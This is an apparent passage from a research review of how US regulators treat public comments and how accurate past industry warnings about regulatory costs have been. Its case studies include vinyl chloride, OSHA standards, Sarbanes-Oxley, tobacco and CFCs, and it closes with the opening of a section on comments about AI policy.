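For *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Golden read the comments on a small set of rules at three federal agencies. Businesses wrote most of the comments at two of the agencies, but she saw little sign that they got the changes they wanted more than other commenters did. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, group her work with other early studies that reached similar conclusions.

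Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) later reached a different conclusion using more data. *A Bias Towards Business?* compared almost 1,700 comments with what happened to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. They may have deferred to businesses because businesses are powerful, or because businesses knew more about what the rules would cost, which would have been a good reason to listen to them more. Counting changes to the rules can't show which explanation is right.

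In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution from industry, nearly all such rules the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued. Companies and their associations filed more than 81% of the comments and took part in every rulemaking, while public interest groups took part in fewer than half. Law students classified each significant change EPA described by whether it weakened or strengthened the rule. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes.

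EPA generally didn't name the companies it was answering, so the study counted every change that weakened a rule as one industry had asked for. A badly drafted rule would attract more industry comments and need more corrections, which could produce the same correlation even if EPA judged every comment on its merits.

Most contact between EPA and outside groups happened before EPA published the proposed rule. EPA logged an average of 178 contacts per rule during that period. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts per rule and another 86 written exchanges that resulted from formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7.

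Some of this early advice seems to have been good. Wagner and colleagues quote interviews by another researcher, Cary Coglianese, in which an EPA official said the agency consulted industry early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Another official praised a trade association for its help even after the association had sued EPA over the same rule. A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, which the company sent to EPA before the agency had really started work. Such a draft could understandably be useful to EPA and alarming to a public interest group. Comments in a docket are only part of what a company tells an agency, and are quite possibly more hostile than the rest.

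Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, measured influence by how companies' share prices changed in the hours after regulators announced a rule. This avoids having to judge whether a change in a rule's wording matters. But a rise in the share price shows only that the rule suits the company better than investors had expected, and the price would rise just as much if the company had misled the regulator.

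### Changes that nobody asked for

Agencies also often revise rules for reasons unconnected with comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models, which they checked against human readers, to break EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They then matched these to 70,075 comments on 36 rules. The method found 12,243 obligations in 29 of the rules. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others.

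Most of the obligations that EPA revised had drawn no comments. A group that objected to clauses at random would therefore see EPA revise about half of them, and could tell its members that the campaign had worked. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports even more turnover.

The comments may not explain the gap between 69% and 51.5%. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the association between comments and revisions was smaller and could have been due to chance. People may comment more on rules that an agency would rewrite anyway.

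Opposition didn't seem to matter more than support. EPA revised 62% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter. Some obligations had both, and the difference is small enough to be chance, but if EPA gave way simply because someone objected, the figure for opposed obligations would probably be clearly higher. The results are consistent with EPA discounting the mere fact of an objection, but also with EPA ignoring all commenters, so they don't prove that it discounted objections correctly.

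### Proposals written with the comments in mind

Suppose an agency wants companies to report incidents within 10 days and expects them to push for longer. It proposes 3 days, the companies protest, and the final rule allows 10. A researcher comparing the proposed and final rules would record a victory for industry, although the agency got what it wanted. Now suppose the agency fears a lawsuit and proposes 20 days from the start. The companies send a mild letter and the deadline stays the same. The researcher would record no influence, although the companies had a great deal of influence on the proposal itself.

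Libgober addresses this problem in another 2020 article, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*. "Endogenous" here means that the comments depend on the proposal, which the agency wrote knowing that comments would follow. A researcher who treats the proposal as the agency's sincere first choice, and every later change as a concession, may therefore overlook bias or wrongly find it.

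*Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter 2013) models an agency that writes its proposed rule to suit Congress and the president, then uses interest groups' comments to win concessions from both in the final rule. Such an agency would welcome a comment that supported the concessions it wanted, whether or not the comment was true.

### Good comments that change nothing

Agencies often discuss a comment at length without changing the rule. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that agencies often cite comments they end up rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. He argues that agencies do this because they want a record that will stand up in court while they stay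 free to choose the policy.

So a citation is weak evidence that a comment persuaded anybody. The other two-thirds may still have been useful. A comment can be right about a problem that the agency can't fix under the statute, or it can give the agency a good reason to keep the text as it is, as an accurate letter supporting a clause would.

The procedure also discourages agencies from accepting large objections. If the final rule differs too much from the proposal, the agency has to publish a second proposal and take comments again. Wagner and colleagues point out that the agency may find it quicker to reject a major criticism and risk a lawsuit. They expect this to hurt public interest groups more than companies. Companies have often helped shape the basic design and want only small adjustments, while a public interest group that arrives later may think the design itself is wrong.

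Sometimes the agency isn't open to argument. Agri and Kleinberg (2021), in *Response of the Environmental Protection Agency to Public Submissions*, examined the 2020 rule that relaxed limits on methane from oil and gas operations and found that reasonable arguments often failed to persuade EPA. BP, Shell and ExxonMobil had all publicly favoured keeping federal methane limits. This seems to go against their interests, though it may do so less than it appears, since these companies sell gas as a cleaner fuel than coal and can afford leak controls more easily than small drillers can. Still, their position deserved some thought from a regulator trying to learn from comments.

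### What officials say they value

Rachel Topazian and two colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators for a 2024 article, *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking*. The regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. People probably remember themselves as more open to evidence than they were, so it would help to have evidence of how the regulators behaved as well.

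In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at rules that had attracted a lot of public attention. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response. Unclear wording is easy to check and fix, so it's not surprising that officials accept these comments most readily.

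Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied letters from members of Congress about rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more likely to cite committee chairs and members of the majority party than to cite their less powerful colleagues, but it was more likely to cite letters of higher quality. The quality of an argument therefore presumably counts for something, though Love found that regulators often cite a comment without changing the rule.

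EPA advises commenters to provide data, alternatives and substitute wording. A commenter who supplies substitute wording has more or less made a conditional objection.

A more direct test is whether comments change the evidence an agency relies on. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, by Costa, Desmarais and Hird, examined this for a major EPA rule by tracking the research that the agency cited in its analysis before and after it read the comments. Fan and Yao summarise the result as evidence that some types of commenter had more influence than others. But a commenter can supply new research and still be selective, which this test does not measure. Tran and colleagues cite a 2017 study of comments on US tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest.

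### The legal reason to object to everything

A commenter also has a reason to raise objections that it doesn't expect the agency to accept. Under US administrative law, a party that doesn't raise a point during the comment period generally can't raise it in court later. Wagner and colleagues give the example of *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. EPA* (2004), in which a federal appeals court held that environmental groups could not make several of their arguments because they had not raised them in written comments. The groups tried to rely on a state's comments, but the court found these too vague to have put EPA on notice.

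A company's lawyer might have a weak argument that would take $5,000 of her time to write up. If she thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading a court to throw out the rule, and a year's delay is worth $20 million to her client, the argument is worth $20,000 on average, so she includes it. The same is true of her other weak arguments, and if she leaves one out, she can't raise it later.

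An agency has to read every comment it receives. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner argued that the law gives parties no reason to filter what they send, so those with the most resources can gain control of a rule through the volume and technical detail of their submissions. Opponents with less money may be unable to follow the argument. The information the agency needs may well be in the submissions but buried in an appendix.

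A large volume of comments burdens an agency even when nobody intends it to. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of EPA's latest revision of its standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement".

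In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators. They found that 80% of the comments were purely informational, although scholars often describe commenting as a form of bargaining in which groups can threaten to sue or to complain to Congress. Richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones.

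This is good evidence against the idea that commenters mostly try to bully agencies, but weaker evidence that the comments were informative in the economic sense. Libgober and Rashin's "informational" category includes statements of what a group prefers as well as hard data, so it would include comments from a trade association that politely opposed every rule. A lawyer can also use a comment to preserve an argument for court without threatening anybody. Courts may defer more to financial regulators than to EPA, as Libgober and Rashin note, which would make threats less useful.

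The threats did give officials some information about who might sue, but not about whether the rule was any good. Nearly every organisation that sued had commented first, and all of those had threatened legal action in their comments. An official could therefore be fairly confident that a company that made no threat wouldn't sue. Very few threats led to a lawsuit, however.

### Mass campaigns

A mass comment campaign is a set of identical or nearly identical letters, usually organised by one group. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 such campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. According to Prasad's summary in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, EPA reviewed most of the comments in detail, but the campaigns produced no substantive changes in the final rules.

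This discounting seems correct, because ten thousand copies of a letter contain the same facts as one copy. The copies do show that many people care enough to click a button, which might matter to an elected politician, but clicking takes almost no effort and the agency isn't counting votes. A campaign may still work by changing the politics around a rule. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, calls this plausible but largely untested.

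Agencies sometimes give comment counts more weight when the counts favor them. After EPA proposed a major water rule in 2014, its administrator told a Senate committee that the agency had received more than a million comments and that nearly 90% supported the proposal. SEJ's *Critics Hear E.P.A.'s Voice in 'Public Comments'* reports that critics thought the agency had helped generate these comments. If an agency helps produce its own support, the 90% figure reveals little about the rule.

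### Fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

An industry-funded campaign to repeal net neutrality produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. The broadband industry group behind it spent $4.2 million on generating and submitting them, or about 50 cents each. The firms it hired to collect real people's consent mostly made up the consent or copied names from old lists. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they ignored warning signs. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of these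 using automated software and invented names.

The two sets of fake comments roughly cancelled out, but millions of genuine comments were mixed in with them, and nobody could tell from the totals what the public thought. A person who had written a careful letter about rural internet service, for example, was competing for attention with comments generated by a teenager's script. The fraud also gave officials an excuse to ignore the genuine comments.

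### Comments written by AI

Form letters are easy to recognise. Tran and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection of comments by flagging any two that were more than 90% alike. They reproduce two letters from one campaign, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, that differ by only a few words. A language model can write each of these people a letter with its own structure and anecdotes, and a check for matching text will no longer group them.

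In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. He submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. In a survey, people did no better than chance at telling his comments from real ones. Weiss then told the government and withdrew the comments.

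Models are now far better, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do this work. *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US rules. It's hard to say what share of comments AI now writes, partly because it's unclear which comments should count. For example, an engineer might use a model to write up her objections but supply the facts and check the result herself.

The damage from a large volume of comments depends on how many the agency can read closely. Suppose 1,000 people write their own letters, and 50 of the letters contain a fact that the agency didn't know. If staff have time to read 500 letters and pick them at random, they will find about 25 of the 50. If somebody then adds 9,000 AI-written letters, all different but none with anything new, staff who still read 500 will find only two or three. Agencies can use software to help sort the letters, but people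 can also use it to make their letters look important.

AI also removes a signal that officials may have relied on without thinking about it. A detailed letter used to take an evening to write, which showed that the writer cared about the rule at least that much. A detailed letter no longer shows this, because AI can produce one in ten seconds. In the theory of costly signals, effort can make a signal credible, and AI removes nearly all of that effort for sincere and insincere writers alike.

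AI could also help small groups comment on rules. Wagner and colleagues found that public interest groups stayed out of most air-toxics rules, and they attribute this partly to the expense of understanding long technical proposals. A three-person charity that used a model to read a 200-page proposal might give the agency facts it would otherwise never have received. However, *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* says that earlier technology helped sophisticated parties game the comment process while shutting others out. AI could have either effect, and I expect the outcome to depend on whether agencies reward checkable facts or length.

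### Charities that comment like their donors

A regulator who distrusts a company may give more weight to a charity that takes the same position. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such agreement is independent by linking comments filed on federal rules between 2003 and 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. The data covered 16,008 comments from 892 large companies and 52,488 from 11,002 non-profits that had received corporate grants.

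A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. This figure comes from comparing the same pair in years with and without a recent grant, so it accounts for some companies and non-profits always being close. The non-profit's comments were also more similar in content to the company's after a grant than at other times. When a recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company.

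Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Under "comments-for-sale", charities change what they write in return for money. Under "facilitation", the company finds charities that already agree with it on an issue and pays for them to be heard. Facilitation would require the company to time its gifts very precisely, because the similarity between the company's and the charity's comments rises within the same pair and over a narrow range of issues, but the data don't rule it out.

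Either way, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant will overestimate how many independent groups were worried enough to write, even though the charity may believe every word of its comment. This is the astroturf problem in Lyon and Maxwell's model, where a secret payment leads a group to speak when it has little at stake. For major rules, agencies received three comments from charities with a financial tie to a commenting company for every five comments from companies. An executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote in an email about its weedkiller Roundup that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

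These figures probably undercount the money, since usable public records don't capture direct gifts from a company or its executives. They also cover only corporate donors, so they don't show whether campaign groups follow wealthy individuals in the same way. A regulator hearing from several safety groups with the same main funder would want to know this.

### A signalling model tested on British lobbying

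Bernhagen (2011), in *Lobbying and Political Influence in Britain*, came closer than the docket studies to testing the theory. He compared a model's predictions about when lobbyists will give useful information and when policymakers will follow their advice with what firms and other groups did about 35 policy proposals by British governments between 2001 and 2007.

The main influence on both sides' behaviour was how much a policymaker could expect to lose from the policy. Bernhagen concludes that this gives lobbyists a strong incentive to give accurate advice or not to lobby at all. He found little evidence that lobbyists can persuade policymakers to adopt policies that benefit the lobbyists and harm everyone else.

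This finding is more optimistic than Yackee and Yackee's, but both may be right. The lobbyists Bernhagen studied had to decide whether an expensive campaign was worth it, while a company that already employs lawyers can add another objection to a docket at little cost. In the theory, the expense helps make the advice believable. But 35 proposals in one country is a small sample, and governments in both Britain and the United States choose what to propose partly with lobbyists in mind.

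None of these studies estimates how often a particular commenter objects to workable rules, which is the number a regulator most needs. Some commenters have records long enough to attempt an estimate. In Bertrand and colleagues' data, Boeing commented on 1,174 rules and the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, commented on 816. To compare each organisation's objection rates on good and bad proposals, researchers would have to code its position on each rule and have outside reviewers rate the proposals without seeing who had objected.

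## Past industry warnings checked against outcomes and internal documents

Docket studies can show that an agency changed a rule after a company complained, but not whether the complaint was true. Two other kinds of evidence are better for checking that. Once a rule has been in force for some years, researchers can compare its actual cost with earlier predictions. Lawsuits also sometimes uncover internal files that show what a company knew when it made its claims.

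### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules, with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. These forecasts came from the agencies, so the results don't prove that industry overstates costs. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own forecasts because companies have a reason to exaggerate.

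A rule can also turn out cheap because companies didn't comply with it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's 1999 working paper of the same title, which covers 25 rules, separates total cost from cost per unit of pollution removed. EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, overestimated unit costs for six rules and underestimated them for six. After OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. But the cost per unit was higher than OSHA had predicted. A steel company that had called the rule too expensive would have had a better case than the low total suggests.

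In the working paper, 12 rules had a total cost below the forecast. Compliance with four of them was very different from what the agency had planned.

Evidence on industry's own forecasts is thinner. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett of spending on pollution-control equipment in each sector. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below the reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data were too coarse to support much more than these comparisons.

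A better-known example is the 1990 law on sulphur dioxide from power plants. Early industry estimates put the cost of removing a ton as high as $1,500, but a permit to emit a ton sold for about $75 in 1997 and $150 by early 1999. Part of the saving came from railway deregulation, which let more low-sulphur coal reach eastern power plants. Neither the companies nor EPA had fully allowed for this.

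The errors in past industry warnings vary so much from rule to rule that a regulator can't adjust for them with a single correction, as it could if the exaggeration were consistent.

Later reviews have found more errors, in forecasts of both costs and benefits. In 2022 EPA concluded that its 2011 cost forecast of $9.6 billion a year for a rule limiting mercury from power plants had been much too high. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) stresses how uncertain energy-sector forecasts are, and adds that some of the benefits an agency expects from a rule may happen without it. Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports on retrospective reviews by the research group Resources for the Future, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, had been roughly right for six and had underestimated them for six. A safety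 group that repeats an agency's forecast of lives saved may therefore be exaggerating too, even if it believes the number.

### Eight workplace standards

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, looked in detail at what happened after OSHA adopted eight standards. Its 1995 report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, gives the following figures. The forecasts are OSHA's, except for vinyl chloride, where OSHA gave none and the figure came from its consultant.

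| Standard and industry studied | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (chemical plants) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile mills) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters recycling scrap) | $150 million in capital | At most $20 million by 1994, with most plants still over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
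| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 (elevators and mills) | $41–69 million a year | Not measurable |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturers) | $49–77 million a year, with larger savings | Almost nobody adopted the optional technology |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 (tall buildings) | A saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

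Costs were below the forecast for four standards and above it for one. The platform rule saved less than OSHA expected, and the other two standards can't be scored. Hospitals spent more than the forecast partly because many chose to go well below the legal limit, since their managers worried about long-term health risks and lawsuits.

Industry's predictions of closures were less accurate than OSHA's cost estimates. Foundries had argued that OSHA's formaldehyde rule would put firms out of business, and grain companies had argued the same about its dust rule. The Office of Technology Assessment found that few foundries and few if any grain facilities closed because of these rules. Most foundries switched to resins containing less formaldehyde, which were already on sale when OSHA wrote the rule, instead of installing the expensive ventilation that OSHA had assumed they would need.

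### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas. In January 1974, the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three men who had worked at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck at most 20 to 30 Americans a year. Other companies soon reported more cases. At the time, OSHA allowed workplace air to contain 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas, a limit it cut to 50 ppm in April. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In May, OSHA proposed allowing no detectable exposure, which meant roughly 1 ppm.

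The plastics industry's trade association said that plants could hardly operate under such a rule. It commissioned a study from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which estimated losses of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. According to *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (1974), a trade-magazine article, these were the losses if every US plant making PVC resin shut down immediately. The study did not estimate the cost of compliance. Public Citizen's *It's an Outrage* (2013) nevertheless lists the 2.2 million jobs as a prediction about the rule. The consultants may well have been right about a total shutdown, but the industry was wrong to suggest that the rule would cause one.

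Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, reported testimony from a vice-president of Tenneco, a large producer, who expected to need two to three years and at least $10 million to reach levels five times the proposed limit. The industry also made a counter-offer to bring PVC plants down to a daily average of 10 ppm, with peaks of no more than 25 ppm, by October 1976. Because this objection was conditional, it would be unfair to describe the industry as opposed to any rule at all.

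OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, largely agreed with the companies. It thought the lowest average that plants could reliably reach was 10 to 15 ppm for those making PVC and 2 to 5 ppm for those making vinyl chloride. The industry gave the same figures in court. Snell got most of its information by visiting plants and companies, so a regulator who treated its report as independent confirmation would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

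OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm anyway. The manufacturers sued and lost in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). The Second Circuit noted that companies had also predicted that the 50 ppm limit would be impossible to meet, then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had testified that it cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months. The rule also let companies give workers respirators where engineering alone could not meet the limit.

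OSHA was not obviously right at the time. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) found the medical case strong but complained that the court had barely examined whether the industry could comply. The industry complied within about 18 months, at roughly a quarter of the cost Snell had estimated. Prices rose and the industry lost a little capacity. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a new "stripping" process that neither OSHA nor the companies had foreseen, and that lowered exposure and improved production.

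The companies' record on the health evidence is harder to excuse than their forecast, which could have been an honest mistake. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass et al., 2005) quotes a 1959 letter in which a Dow Chemical toxicologist told his counterpart at Goodrich that he expected 500 ppm, the accepted limit, to cause "rather appreciable injury" to anyone who breathed it throughout every working day. He asked Goodrich to keep this in confidence. Two years later Dow recommended 50 ppm, but the rest of the industry stayed at 500.

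By January 1973 the manufacturers also knew of European experiments in which rats developed liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. Accounts differ on when they told the government. The Second Circuit gave the date as July 1973. But Marcus Key, who ran the federal institute for occupational safety research, wrote in a 1974 letter to *Chemical & Engineering News* that the industry's delegation did not mention liver tumours at the July meeting. He said the institute learned of the results only in January 1974, on the day Goodrich reported the deaths. The industry still disputes parts of this history. In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, Price (2005) replied to Sass and colleagues for the American Chemistry Council and accused them of misrepresentation, though mainly over EPA's later assessment of the gas.

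A regulator in 1974 could have learned more by asking for the companies' animal data than by arguing about their cost forecasts, because the companies already had the data but could only guess at the costs.

### Two warnings that held up

OSHA's lead standard worked out differently. In 1978 the agency cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Most parties agreed that smelters could get to about 100 with ordinary equipment, but many doubted that engineering could achieve 50. OSHA was counting on new smelting technology, but the only American scrap smelter to use the leading version went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most plants hadn't reached even the old limit of 200.

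The sceptics were right about the engineering. Workers' blood lead still fell appreciably, mostly because smelters relied on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene, and because the wider environment contained less lead. It is hard to say what the industry could have done if pressed, because the price of lead had collapsed and OSHA had enforced the engineering requirement weakly. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the industry would have shrunk much more if smelters had spent what OSHA expected.

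Financial regulation offers a clearer case. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess the controls behind their financial reports, and auditors to check that assessment. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the managers' part would cost an average of about $91,000 a year per company. Companies complained that the estimate was far too low.

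They were right that the SEC's estimate was too low. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. About $1.3 million of this was extra auditors' fees, which the SEC's figure had left out, but the rest was still more than 30 times the SEC's estimate. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the error, because the surveyed companies averaged about $5 billion in revenue, while the SEC's average included thousands of small firms. The association also had a reason to report high costs, since it wanted lighter rules. But the SEC's own survey, published in 2009, found an average total cost of $2.87 million before the SEC and the audit regulator eased the requirements in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards.

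The companies also underestimated the cost. In the association's earlier surveys, they expected to spend an average of $1.93 million when asked in January 2004 and $3.14 million when asked that July. A regulator who divided industry's estimates by four, based on the vinyl chloride case, would have made her forecast worse. One reason costs were higher than expected was a demanding auditing standard that the audit regulator issued in 2004, after the SEC had made its estimate.

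Companies also had less room to comply with section 404 by finding a substitute. A foundry can buy a different resin to meet a limit on a gas, but a company that has to document and test thousands of internal controls mostly needs people to do the work. A reporting or auditing rule for AI companies may be more like section 404 than like a gas limit, at least until software can do most of the documentation.

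### Tobacco and the indoor-air rule

In 1994 OSHA proposed an indoor-air rule that would have confined smoking at work to separately ventilated rooms. The proposal drew more than 100,000 comments, and the tobacco companies fought it hard. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

Katherine Bryan-Jones and Lisa Bero reconstructed the campaign from the documents, public comments, and press coverage in a 2003 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They found that the companies tried to keep the scientific debate going, delay the proceedings, redefine what the rule should cover, and recruit and help unions and businesses that would oppose it. These four strategies would have been equally useful to the companies whether second-hand smoke was deadly or harmless, so OSHA could learn little about smoke from the continuing debate or the number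 of employers who wrote in.

Philip Morris also had relevant evidence of its own. During the 1980s, a laboratory it owned tested sidestream smoke on animals. This smoke comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of second-hand smoke. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz later found the unpublished results in the company's files and described them in *Tobacco Control* in 2005. Gram for gram, sidestream smoke was more toxic to the animals than the smoke that smokers inhale. The results were directly relevant to a question that the industry was telling OSHA was still open, although they couldn't establish how many office workers would fall ill, because the experiments used much higher doses than anyone breathes at a desk.

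Some of the industry's criticisms persuaded a judge. In 1998 a federal court in North Carolina threw out parts of EPA's 1993 report on second-hand smoke and criticised how the agency had selected its evidence. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2002 because the report wasn't an agency action that courts could review. It didn't decide whether the criticisms were correct.

OSHA withdrew the proposal in December 2001, noting that many states, cities and employers had restricted smoking in the meantime.

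### DuPont and CFCs

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed restrictions, but it said in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. This made its objection conditional, but the condition was loose because DuPont could decide for itself which evidence was reputable.

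In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The next year, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use. DuPont still resisted going further, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science didn't call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced that it would phase out CFC production.

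Regulators learned from the 1986 statement that substitutes mainly required money and time, which only a producer was likely to know. They had less reason to treat the statement as an admission about the ozone layer. DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes, and Harrington and colleagues cite a suggestion that it saw the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. If so, supporting the limits was in its interest. But a company with that motive would want to be fairly sure the substitutes worked, so its support was still good evidence that the limits were feasible.

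The 1988 reversal is better evidence that DuPont's position depended on the facts, because it came within days of the panel's findings. A blanket opponent would have found fault with the panel. But DuPont may only have been accepting the inevitable, since the treaty had already put its old market into decline.

Cost forecasts for the limits changed over the same period. The 1999 working paper draws on a study by James Hammitt, who compared a May 1986 estimate from the research institute RAND with one EPA published in August 1988. RAND's estimate was too high, and EPA's was roughly right or somewhat too low. Chemists had searched hard for alternatives in the two years between the estimates. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make HFC-134a, which was used in most new American car air conditioners after 1991.

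### The warnings that nobody can check

The cost comparisons in these studies cover only rules that took effect, so they can understate how often industry warnings were right. Suppose an industry calls all 100 of an agency's proposals ruinous and is right about 30 of them. The agency recognises 20 of those 30, drops them and adopts the other 80 proposals. A researcher who checks the adopted rules will find that the warning was false for 70 of the 80, or 88%, although it was false for only 70% of the original proposals. This bias grows as the agency drops more of the proposals that the industry was right about.

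These studies can also undercount false warnings, because they omit any that blocked a rule. They don't include OSHA's indoor-air rule, for example, because it never took effect.

Researchers also can't choose rules at random. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts and found only 25 rules with usable cost figures from both before and after the rule took effect. Eight of the 25 used tradable permits or similar incentives. Such rules are rare in practice but produce good price data. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight.

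Companies' complaints can affect an agency's cost forecasts. If a draft estimate is far too low, the companies that would have to pay will say so, and the agency may correct it. Nobody has the same reason to complain about an estimate that is too high. Final forecasts will therefore tend to be too high, partly because industry's valid objections have already removed the low ones. Those objections were informative, but companies get no credit for them when final forecasts are compared with actual costs.

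A forecast can also be wrong because people responded to the rule. In the 1970s, officials setting a limit for the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took precautions once the limit was official, and they destroyed three animals.

If a company says a rule would be ruinous this year, and its protests delay the rule for three years while engineers find a cheaper method, the low final cost doesn't show that the warning was false. Harrington and colleagues think some of the apparent false alarms arose this way. But delay doesn't always make a rule cheaper. EPA's vehicle inspection programme started long after its 1992 deadline but still cost substantially more than the agency had estimated.

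## What comments on AI policy contain

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to compare their costs with what companies predicted, so researchers judging the quality of advice on AI have mostly had to study the advice itself. They have counted the sources that commenters cite, sorted commenters by outlook and, in one European case, compared what organisations wrote with the boxes they ticked.

### Who cites sources

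Tran and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched the Federal Register for notices about AI and kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and then removed supplementary attachments, unreadable files and near-duplicate letters. That left 2,664 comments, which they list under only 26 dockets in one of their statistical models.

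The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each sentence that cited a source, along with its link, footnote or reference. They checked the results against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were right, counting near matches. It was about 80% accurate on links and footnotes. The researchers then used simple rules, another language model and some manual sorting to divide 26,540 citations into websites (54%), research articles (20%), government documents (19%) and legal sources (6%).

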